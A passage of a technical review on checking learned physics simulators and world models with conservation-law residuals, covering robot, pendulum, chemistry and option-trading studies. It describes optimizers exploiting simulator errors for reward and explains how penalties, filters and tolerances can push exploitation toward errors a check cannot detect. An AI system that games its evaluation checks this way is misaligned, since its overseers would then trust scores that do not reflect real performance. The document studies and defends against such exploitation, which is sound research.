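Schäfer and colleagues then varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7. In the physics simulator, the trained walker's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, and its residual rose somewhat as the floor became more slippery. The residual of the imagined rollouts didn't change measurably. They conclude that the model continues motions without representing the forces that cause them.

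The experiment doesn't fully support this. Before each rollout, the model received only five observations, covering an eighth of a second and less than one gait cycle, which may reveal little about the floor. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A model that only continued velocities would also have a residual near zero, not one 180 times too high. Still, changing a physical condition and checking whether the residual changes is a useful test, because a single residual can't distinguish correct dynamics from merely continuing velocities.

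### Eighty falls outside the simulator

The ANYmal study also contains a clear case of policies exploiting a learned simulator. Singh trained policies inside three rebuilt simulators and then ran them in a MuJoCo model of the robot, built by hand from the manufacturer's description. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the rebuilt simulators, but in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo.

Their scores did not indicate a problem. They earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in imagination, while a policy trained in the released simulator earned 2.07 and fell in only 10% of its MuJoCo episodes.

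Much of this is explained by the training data, which cover 200 seconds of walking with no falls, so the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history up to a real fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

Singh reports no kinematic residual or other physical test on these policies' rollouts, so it is unknown whether one would have caught them. Distance from the training data did distinguish them. Their imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of a policy that walks well, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator.

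The kinematic residual might well have missed them, since angles and speeds can agree even when the robot should be falling. A momentum check is more likely to catch them. If the 57-kilogram robot's centre of mass stays at a steady height for a tenth of a second while the simulator predicts that no foot touches the ground, nothing supplies the roughly 56 newton-seconds of upward momentum needed to offset gravity. But a network also predicts the contacts. If it wrongly predicts firm footing, the check would pass, because the feet could in principle supply whatever force the motion needs.

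### An energy-like quantity in the hidden state

Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) could test the energy of imagined trajectories because their networks predicted physical states. DreamerV3 instead encodes its past observations in a hidden vector. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) asked whether that vector contains something like energy when the model is trained only on video.

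Bao trained three copies of the world model on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, with no motor and no physical labels, and kept 52 further videos for analysis. To make the search manageable, Bao reduced the hidden vector to its 12 main directions of variation and formed all 1,819 products of up to four of these coordinates. A candidate C is a weighted sum of the products, with the score

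ratio(C) = (average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C)

A conserved quantity has a ratio near zero. The denominator excludes trivial quantities that are the same everywhere, because their variance is zero. Finding the weights with the lowest ratio is a standard eigenvalue problem.

Functions of the energy, such as its square, also score well. Bao therefore chose among the best eight candidates using the fact that, in mechanics, the gradient of the energy determines how the state moves. The search used only hidden states and the model's own transitions.

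In all three models, the search found a quantity that had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the pendulum's true energy. That alone proves little, because the same search found quantities with correlations from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained networks. A pendulum has so few degrees of freedom that almost any record of its angle and speed contains the energy in some form.

The damped controls are better evidence. Bao trained three more models on a pendulum that loses 17% of its energy per swing. Every trajectory of this pendulum ends at the same resting point, so any continuous quantity that stays constant along each trajectory must have the same value on all of them.

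| Measure | Frictionless pendulum | Damped pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with energy | 0.967 to 0.975 | 0.018 to 0.090 |
| Variance within a trajectory as a share of total variance | 0.007% to 0.013% | 20% to 27% |

The figures in the last row come from runs in which the model received every real frame. When it ran forward on its own predictions, C drifted. Bao then corrected the hidden state z at every step:

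z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / |∇C|²

C₀ is the value of C at the start of the rollout, and ∇C points in the direction in which C increases fastest. With α = 1, the correction would remove the whole drift to a first approximation. At the strongest setting Bao tried, α = 0.4, the error in the predicted video over 50 steps fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. The same correction with random polynomials raised the error by a median of 54%, and on the damped models it raised the error by only 0.5%.

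So the drift contributes to the prediction error, but probably only a little. The evidence is weaker for one of the three models, where 3 of 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like quantity over the range of settings, and the best of them cut the error by 22%. Bao also measured the improvement on the same 52 videos used to find C.

The main gap for an engineer looking for exploits is that the pendulum had no motor. An optimizer can affect a simulator only through actions, and if the pendulum had a motor, C should change according to the work the motor does. The engineer would need to know how much work corresponds to a given change in C. Even then, the test would only check the model against itself, so it couldn't detect that the model had learned the wrong rod length.

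### The object that several rollouts imply

*IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tests whether a learned simulator is simulating the right object, using only the motion it predicts. A puck hits a box at a known speed, and the box slides to a stop. How far it slides depends on its mass and its friction with the table. Many combinations of the two give the same distance, since a light box on a rough table can slide as far as a heavy one on a smooth table.

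They ran MuJoCo over a grid of speeds, masses and friction values to build a table of sliding distances. They then used the learned simulator to predict pushes at five speeds, and searched the table for the mass and friction that best fit all five distances. The self-disagreement is the root-mean-square error of this fit in the logarithm of distance, and it is zero if a single mass and friction value fit all five distances exactly. With perfect predictions, the fit recovered the true masses and friction values almost exactly.

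A simulator's rollouts can agree with each other and still describe the wrong object. Suppose the box's sliding distance grows with the square of the puck's speed, as in the simplest textbook model. If the simulator predicts 50 millimetres at 1 metre per second and 200 millimetres at 2 metres per second, both predictions fit a single box. But if the real box slid only 25 millimetres at 1 metre per second, the predictions fit a different box from the real one.

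IMPLY therefore adds two real pushes of the same object to the fit, which Mehta and Baviskar call anchoring. If all five predictions are twice as long as they should be and the two observations are correct, the self-disagreement is zero, but the best fit to all seven has an error of 0.31.

They tried both scores on four artificial simulators with known faults, using 200 objects.

| Artificial simulator | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement | Actual error |
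|---|---|---|---|
| Correct physics | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Different mass and friction in every rollout | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Typical slide, whatever the object | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.368 |
| Object never moves | 4.715 | 4.114 | 6.516 |

The simulator that ignores the object is as wrong as the one that keeps changing it, but its predictions disagree with one another by almost the same amount as those of a simulator with correct physics.

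The same thing happened with V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that predicts the output of a video encoder. Mehta and Baviskar fine-tuned it on this scene and gave it two earlier pushes as input before each prediction. When the pushes were of the same object, the correlation between predicted and true sliding distance across 300 objects was 0.91. When they were of a different object, it was 0.05. The self-disagreement was 0.159 with the same object and 0.153 with a different one, so it didn't distinguish the two cases. The anchored disagreement was 0.195 with the same object and 0.299 with a different one, and it was lower with the same object for 73% of the objects.

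Anchored disagreement also helped to choose between rollouts. For each object, Mehta and Baviskar produced three sets of predictions: one after the model received that object's pushes, one after it received another object's, and one after it received none. Choosing the set with the lowest anchored disagreement gave an average error of 0.306, close to the 0.303 from always choosing the most accurate set. Choosing by self-disagreement gave 0.463.

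The anchored score is a reference check that uses two observed pushes in place of a scale. It needs a trustworthy physics simulator for the type of contact involved, and Mehta and Baviskar built theirs for only one type. They were also unable to test a model that generates video. After fine-tuning, Cosmos-Predict2 reproduced the scene accurately, but the box moved 26 millimetres at every speed, while the true distance ranged from 26 to 159 millimetres.

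### How MiraBench scores video

If the output is only video, a person or a program has to measure the motion. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates twelve versions of video models that predict the outcome of a robot's actions. Software scores all twelve, and Yang and colleagues validated the scoring using 16,704 judgments that trained annotators made on 906 generated videos.

One of MiraBench's two kinds of test for physical adherence checks for objects that change when they shouldn't. The software takes 20 evenly spaced frames and pairs each of the first ten with the frame ten places later. InternVL3-78B, a model that takes images and text as input, compares the main object's shape, material, size and colour in each pair. A video starts with 100 points and loses ten for every pair the model labels inconsistent. With a second prompt, the model checks whether an object that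 was hidden for a while is still the same object. Its judgments on the two prompts agreed with the annotators' 87% and 85% of the time.

The other test measures motion. A tracking program, SAM2.1, follows the object's centre from frame to frame. Under constant gravity or constant friction, position should be a quadratic function of time, so the software fits a quadratic to each stretch of falling or sliding and multiplies three factors:

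- whether the acceleration points the right way,
- whether its size fits the distance covered and the time taken, and
- whether it is the same in both halves of the stretch.

The score also depends on four features of the landing. One is close to an energy check, because the score drops if the second bounce is higher than the first.

Ninety of the 100 points come from arithmetic. The other ten come from a vision-language model, which checks for a recognizable scene that contains motion. If the model finds no motion, the video can score at most five. Yang and colleagues write that the motion score matches human grades well on 89 videos, but they don't give a percentage.

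The size test compares the acceleration with the object's own path, not with 9.8 metres per second squared. An apple that falls with a constant acceleration of 2 metres per second squared would therefore pass both this test and any energy self-check. Detecting the error would require knowing the real scale of the scene, which a video alone doesn't provide.

The table shows five of the twelve versions. To score failure preservation, the researchers change an action so that it should fail, for example by halving the grip force, then use InternVL3-78B to judge whether the predicted outcome changes. All scores run from 0 to 100.

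| Model | Object stays the same | Same object after being hidden | Motion | Completes the task | Preserves failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 21.3 | 58.7 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | 43.3 | 64.0 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| Wan 2.1 | 51.7 | 67.3 | 18.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Happy Horse | 92.0 | 94.0 | 12.7 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 85.7 | 100.0 | 14.6 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

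The motion scores are very low. If all of Happy Horse's videos earned the ten points for a clear scene with motion, its score of 12.7 would leave only 3 out of 100 for the physics. The low scores may be partly due to the test itself, since an apple in a robot's hand also counts as motion, but its path depends on the arm and needn't be quadratic.

DreamDojo-GR1 is DreamDojo after further training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot. This training improved all the physical scores and raised task completion from 14 to 92, but it halved failure preservation. A video of a successful grasp can contain no physical errors and still be the wrong prediction for a hand that barely grips. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in failure preservation to training data consisting mostly of successes. Similarly, the ANYmal simulators were trained on data without falls and almost never predicted one.

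### Whether conservation predicts usefulness

The most direct evidence comes from chemistry. An interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing quantum-mechanical calculations that need more computation. Chemists use it as a learned simulator by letting the atoms move under the predicted forces, often for millions of steps.

Some of these networks predict only an energy E and compute the forces as its negative gradient, F = −∇E, so the total work on an atom that travels around a closed path is zero. Other networks predict the forces directly. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, reports that computing the gradient takes two to three times as much computation as direct prediction. But direct prediction doesn't guarantee zero work around a closed path. If the work isn't zero, it is positive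 in one direction and negative in the other, so an optimizer that can choose the direction could gain energy on every lap.

Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, propose energy conservation as a test for these networks. They simulate isolated groups of atoms for 100 picoseconds and measure how far the total energy drifts. Using the gradient isn't enough to pass. For a standard integrator with time step Δt, the energy error after a time T is at most

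C Δt² + C_N Δt^N T

The first term is a fluctuation that doesn't grow with the length of the run, and the second is a drift that does. N is the number of continuous derivatives the energy has, and C_N depends on their size. If the predicted energy has jumps or sharp bends, the drift can be large even though the forces are exact gradients.

Fu and colleagues trained variants of their network, eSEN, changing one feature at a time to see which design choices matter. The table gives results for inorganic materials.

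| Variant | Average force error on test data (meV/Å) | Conserves energy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard eSEN | 43.96 | yes |
| Predicts forces directly | 43.62 | no |
| Considers a limited number of neighbouring atoms | 44.11 | no |
| Doesn't fade out distant atoms smoothly | 44.69 | no |

The force errors differ by less than 3%, so force error alone gives no reason to prefer the standard version. In the last two variants, the energy doesn't change smoothly when atoms enter or leave the set that the network considers.

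Violations did harm some predictions. The direct-force network eqV2 scored 0.815 at identifying stable materials, close to eSEN's 0.831, where 1 is perfect. But its error in predicting thermal conductivity was 1.68, compared with eSEN's 0.34. The conductivity calculation depends on how the forces change when atoms move very slightly. For a related property, vibrational entropy, eqV2's average error was 224 joules per kelvin per mole when the calculation moved atoms by 0.01 ångströms and 26 when it moved them by 0.2, while eSEN's was 13.

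Among the networks that passed the energy test, those with lower errors on test data also predicted physical properties better. This relationship was much weaker when the failing networks were included. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest checking conservation first and then using test error to compare the networks that pass. Checking conservation isn't enough on its own, because a network that predicts zero forces conserves energy perfectly.

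Some chemists doubt that every task needs strict conservation. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a model that predicts forces and energy with separate networks and beats leading models on its target benchmarks, although its forces don't conserve energy. It cites work suggesting that such forces are good enough for finding stable structures, where the atoms settle into a nearby minimum, and that very accurate models may stay usable in longer simulations. However, *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) warns that direct-force models can drift and become unstable in long runs. A thermostat, which adds or removes heat to hold the temperature steady, can correct small violations, but it disturbs the statistics of the simulation. It also hides the error from a check of total energy alone, so an audit has to count the thermostat's heat as an outside flow.

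The evidence for robots is more limited and concerns the kinematic residual, not energy. Singh trained policies inside the released ANYmal simulator and eight compressed copies. Policies trained in the three simulators with residuals between 3.3 and 3.5 walked, while those trained in the six with residuals of 7.0 or more fell or stood still.

Singh then fine-tuned the released simulator on MuJoCo data and saved 18 copies along the way. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, at both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Choosing the three best simulators by either of these errors would have given three whose policies failed. Choosing by the kinematic residual would have given the original and two copies, all of which produced working policies. However, with only 19 closely related simulators, the planned comparison between the residual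 and the eight-step error was inconclusive.

The best ranking came from running an existing walking policy inside each simulator and measuring how well it followed its commands. This score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the success of newly trained policies. Singh cautions that the score may only measure how much each simulator differed from the one in which the existing policy was trained.

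## What happens when the optimizer is trained against the check

Most of the checks so far apply to trajectories the optimizer has already chosen. An engineer who finds a residual useful will be tempted to use it during the search or training. That can improve the results, but it changes what a low residual means afterwards.

### Four uses of a residual

| Use | How it works | What a later zero residual still proves |
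|---|---|---|
| Audit | The engineer computes the residual after the search, and it never affects the search | The trajectory obeys the law, and the search found no higher-scoring one that breaks it |
| Filter | The search discards trajectories whose residual exceeds a limit | The trajectory obeys the law |
| Penalty | The score or training loss gets worse as the residual grows | The trajectory obeys the law, perhaps only because breaking it cost more than it earned |
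| Built-in law | The simulator's equations force the residual to zero | The code implements the law |

A passing trajectory supports different conclusions about the simulator depending on whether the check was an audit applied after an unrestricted search or a filter applied during the search. An unrestricted search would have returned any higher-scoring violation it found, so a pass is evidence that none was easy to find. A filtered search returns only trajectories that pass, even if the simulator has many energy bugs, and such a simulator probably has other faults too.

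An audit also becomes a filter if the engineer reruns the search until a policy passes. Suppose 80% of runs end in an exploit that breaks the energy balance, 10% in an exploit that doesn't, and 10% in legitimate motion. An engineer who runs the search once and gives up if the audit fails uses an exploit 10% of the time, while one who keeps going until a policy passes uses an exploit 50% of the time.

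### Where the exploitation goes

Penalizing violations lowers the score of every exploit that breaks the checked law but doesn't change the scores of other exploits. The optimizer then returns the trajectory that scores best with the penalty included. If that trajectory is still an exploit, it is likely to be one the check can't detect, even if the check would have caught the exploit it replaced.

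This argument holds only if the simulator contains errors that leave no residual. That condition is hard to dispute, since a simulator that omits air drag or makes motors too strong still passes a self-check, and conservation laws often leave many wrong states undetected.

The search also has to find these errors. The hide-and-seek agents discovered box riding only after 380 million episodes, so a shorter run would have missed it. But optimizers have often found a new exploit after someone blocked the old one. When William Punch's group stopped their search from putting all the carbon atoms at one point, the next results broke a different physical law. The robotic fish is a closer match because a limit on tail speed only led the policy to use smaller, faster strokes, which break no conservation law. Neither group penalized a conservation residual, so both cases are indirect evidence.

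Finally, the optimizer will shift to errors the check misses only if they raise the score more than legitimate motion does, and that depends on what is being scored. With realistic motors, a closed energy balance protects a height score but not a distance score, so I expect this shift to be a bigger problem for running and throwing than for jumping.

An engineer can test whether the optimizer has moved from exploiting one kind of error to another by training against one conservation law and checking a different one. If penalizing the energy residual makes the momentum residual grow, the exploitation has moved. This test doesn't help if the exploitation has moved to errors that can't be detected by checking any conservation law.

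Removing the easy exploits can make the result worse if harder ones remain. A filter can't raise the best available score, so the remaining exploits can't score higher than the ones it removed, but the real value can fall by more than the score does. Suppose the unrestricted search returns a jump that scores 10 points, 2 of which come from free energy, so it is really worth 8. With the filter, the search might return a motion that scores 9 by relying on motors that are too strong and is really worth 3. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether removing the easy exploits helps.

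### Pegs that sink into the walls

An experiment in robotic assembly supports the reply. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to insert pegs into holes with about half a millimetre of clearance. The simulator lets the parts overlap, and the paper warns that a policy can exploit such errors to collect reward. Overlap breaks a state constraint, not a conservation law, but it raises the same question about training.

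In each episode, their software takes 1,000 points on and inside the peg and records the greatest depth d by which any of them has sunk into the other part. They compared four ways of using d:

- The baseline ignores it.
- The filter leaves an episode out of the policy update if d exceeds 1 millimetre.
- The weighting multiplies the episode's return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), which is 1 without overlap and 0.24 when d equals the constant ε.
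- The last method filters and also weights the remaining episodes.

The first three methods never got above 40% success in simulation. The combination reached 84.9% to 87.6%, depending on whether the count included every insertion or only those with little overlap.

The other methods did badly even when insertions with deep overlap counted as successes, so sinking into the wall wasn't a good way to complete the task. It may still have earned reward, because the reward also depends on the peg's distance from its goal, and a peg that sinks into the wall can get closer without going in. If so, the check helped by removing the incentive to do this. Tang and Lin's complete system, with several other new methods, succeeded in 83% to 99% of trials on a real robot. The four methods were compared in simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the check contributed to the real robot's success.

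*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) kept the overlap term and applied the method to 100 pairs of parts. The *IndustReal* recipe averaged 38% success in simulation, and adding a reward for following reversed disassembly paths raised the average to 81.5%. The team first had to edit the part shapes, because most of the original computer models overlapped slightly even when correctly assembled. A strict overlap filter would discard correct insertions of parts modeled this way.

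In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) chose ten of these tasks on which policies trained in the *AutoMate* style succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. On a real robot, success fell to between 65% and 80% on the four tasks with tabulated results. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to mismatched dynamics and inaccurate position inputs, and half an hour of further training on the real robot raised success to between 95% and 100%. They don't say whether the simulated training kept the overlap term, so the drop isn't a direct test of that term.

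### A penalty on impossible prices

*Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, November 2025) compares a penalty with a filter, although its laws are financial. Zhang trained policies to trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. The prices of different options on the same asset constrain each other. For example, an option to buy can't be cheaper than an otherwise identical one that expires sooner, or traders could make a riskless profit.

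Zhang generated artificial market data that always obey these laws and trained a world model on them without enforcing the laws. The model's predictions sometimes break the laws, so a policy trained inside it can earn profits that are impossible in the generated market. Zhang trained some policies with a penalty for violations. For the filter, Zhang trained a policy on profit alone and used the violations only to choose among saved versions of it.

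| Policy | Mean profit per step | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| Penalty weight 5 | −0.0202 | 0.0065 |
| Penalty weight 10 | −0.0175 | 0.0037 |
| Penalty weight 20 | −0.0204 | 0.0040 |
| Penalty weight 40 | −0.0092 | 0.0047 |
| Filter | −0.0223 | 0.0079 |
| Never trades | 0.0191 | 0.0055 |

The penalty nearly halved the violations at a weight of 10, but they rose again at higher weights. A perfect optimizer couldn't produce that pattern. Suppose it maximizes P − λL, where P is the profit, L the violation and λ the penalty weight. Let policy 1 be the best at weight λ₁ and policy 2 the best at a larger weight λ₂. Then

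P₁ − λ₁L₁ ≥ P₂ − λ₁L₂

P₂ − λ₂L₂ ≥ P₁ − λ₂L₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0, so the heavier penalty can't increase the violation and, by the first inequality, can't increase the profit either. Zhang proves a version of this trade-off and presents the lower profit as a drawback of obeying the law. But P is the profit inside the world model, so a drop in P is not a real loss if that profit could never have been earned outside the model.

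The rise in violations must therefore come from imperfect training or noise, and Zhang cautions that the results use only one or a few random seeds. All the trained policies in the table also lost money, even inside the world model. A policy that had found a lucrative exploit should have made a profit there, so these results are weak evidence about exploitation.

The study also could not have detected displacement. Zhang calculates what a policy would have earned if each predicted set of prices were replaced by the nearest lawful set, and counts only the difference as exploitation. Profit from prices that are lawful but wrong therefore counts as legitimate.

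### How an optimizer uses up a tolerance

A filter needs a tolerance above the numerical floor. If extra energy raises the score, the optimizer will tend to use the whole tolerance. Suppose the filter accepts any step that adds at most 0.1% to a robot's kinetic energy without a source. Over 500 steps, which is half a second at one millisecond each, the gain compounds to

1.001⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.65

The robot ends up with 65% more kinetic energy and moves 28% faster, although every step passed.

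Ordinary numerical error rarely adds up like this. If the error at each step is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1% and +0.1%, most of it cancels, and the total after 500 steps is typically about 1.3%. A limit on the cumulative residual can therefore be much tighter than 65%.

The cumulative residual has to be the sum of the signed errors. In the same ordinary run, their absolute values add up to about 25%, so a limit on that sum would have to be at least that high. An optimizer that gained 0.05% at every step would stay within it and still end up with 28% more energy. A limit on the signed total could be about 4%, three times the typical value. It has to apply throughout the run, not just at the end. The optimizer can still gain up to 4%, so the time step has to be small enough that the permitted gain hardly affects the score.

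Penalties have a similar weakness, which depends on their formula. Many training losses sum the squared residual at each step. For the hopper that gained 4 joules in six steps, this gives 6 × (4/6)² ≈ 2.7. If it gained the same 4 joules evenly over 250 steps, the sum would be only 250 × (4/250)² = 0.064. Training against this penalty therefore favours small violations spread over the whole run, which a per-step check is worst at finding.

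Squaring the total residual R avoids this problem but never removes the violation completely. One free joule lifts the 5-kilogram hopper by about 2 centimetres. If the score is the height in centimetres and the penalty is wR², the net benefit of R free joules is

2R − wR²

The penalized score is largest at R = 1/w, so a heavier penalty shrinks the violation but always leaves some. With a penalty of wR on energy gains, every violation lowers the score once w exceeds 2, but to choose w the engineer must know how much score a joule adds.

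### Eighty-four models of Acrobot

An engineer can also apply the penalty while training a learned simulator, hoping that a network that respects physical law will predict better. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this on Acrobot, a double pendulum, by training 84 small neural networks, twelve at each of seven penalty weights, including zero. The penalty was a weighted sum of the squared violations of Acrobot's known constraints in each one-step prediction.

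They then ran each network forward on its own predictions and counted the steps until its error passed a threshold. Networks trained without a penalty averaged 45.9 steps. The table compares the other networks with these.

| Penalty weight | One-step error (ratio) | Residual over a rollout (ratio) | Change in accurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | −1.3 |
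| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.99 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.83 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 7.54 | 0.87 | −20.0 |
| 100 | 64.2 | 0.79 | −36.8 |

The heaviest penalty reduced the residual by 21%, but the one-step error grew 64-fold and the rollouts stayed accurate for only about nine steps. No weight kept them accurate for longer. The differences at the three lightest weights are too small to interpret, since they change sign with the error threshold, but at weights of 10 and 100 the rollouts lost accuracy much sooner, whatever the threshold. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael explain the small drop in the residual by noting that the penalty acts on single predictions, while the residual is measured over a hundred-step rollout.

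In the twelve networks trained without a penalty, the residual predicted long-run accuracy less well than the one-step error did. The rank correlation with the number of accurate steps had a magnitude of 0.77 for the residual and 0.93 for the one-step error. However, an engineer can compute the residual without knowing the true motion. The comparison excludes the other 72 networks because training them against the residual distorted its relationship with accuracy.

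The experiment shows that an engineer can lower the residual and get a much worse simulator. It doesn't test displacement, because no planner searched these networks for exploits.

### Conservation by construction

A network can also conserve energy because its equations leave no alternative. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, a paper from 2019, popularized one design. The network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H, its learned energy. The simulator then computes the motion from

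q̇ = ∂H/∂p

ṗ = −∂H/∂q

The learned energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)q̇ + (∂H/∂p)ṗ = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This is true for any smooth function H, including the output of a network with random weights. Even an untrained simulator therefore passes an energy self-check, apart from integration error.

A mass on a spring shows how such a simulator can be wrong. If the true energy is ½(p² + q²) and the learned energy is ½(p² + 1.21q²), the simulated spring is 21% too stiff. A mass released from q = 1 then passes the centre with p = 1.1 instead of 1. The self-check passes because the learned energy stays at 0.605 throughout, but a reference check fails because the true energy rises from 0.5 to 0.605.

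Trained networks behave the same way. *Benchmarking Energy-Conserving Neural Networks for Learning Dynamics from Data* (2020) compares ten energy-conserving models. Each conserved its own learned energy, but the true energy of its predicted trajectories drifted. *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints* (2020) reports that all tested models roughly conserved the true energy of a single pendulum. On chaotic pendulums with three and five links, the true energy soon diverged in the standard Hamiltonian networks. Networks that enforced the fixed link lengths as separate constraints did better.

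The built-in law can also be wrong for the system. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) tests a network on recordings of a real pendulum, which loses some energy to friction. The network roughly conserved energy anyway, and the paper notes that friction would have to be modeled separately. A planner using such a network as a simulator could rely on a swing that never dies down.

Some developers nudge each prediction towards the right energy, as Bao did with DreamerV3's hidden state. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tried this with a diffusion model, a network that generates each change of state by gradually removing noise from a random sample. After each step, they corrected the state towards its starting energy, as estimated by a second network. The predicted trajectories were close to the true ones, but their energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as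 much. The ratios are so large mainly because the true energy hardly varied. For the pendulum, the standard deviation of the energy along a predicted trajectory was 0.023, under 0.2% of the range of energies in the data. That error is small for many purposes, but an optimizer could accumulate it over a long run.

Bukowski and colleagues also show that a network trained to find a conserved quantity may find the wrong one. They trained a network, without energy labels, to produce a number that changed little from step to step but differed between trajectories. This number explained 71% of the variation in energy for a projectile but less than 0.1% for a pendulum and a spring. One reason may be that the training loss squared the change at each step, which hardly penalizes slow drift. An engineer who used such a number in a penalty could drive the residual to zero without constraining the energy.

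A reference check can still reveal errors in a simulator that conserves its own energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) compares Hamiltonian networks with unconstrained networks that predict rates of change directly. At the same trajectory error, both violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount, and the violation grew with the error in both. The Hamiltonian structure kept the learned energy constant, not the true energy, so drift in the true energy remained a useful sign of wrong predictions.
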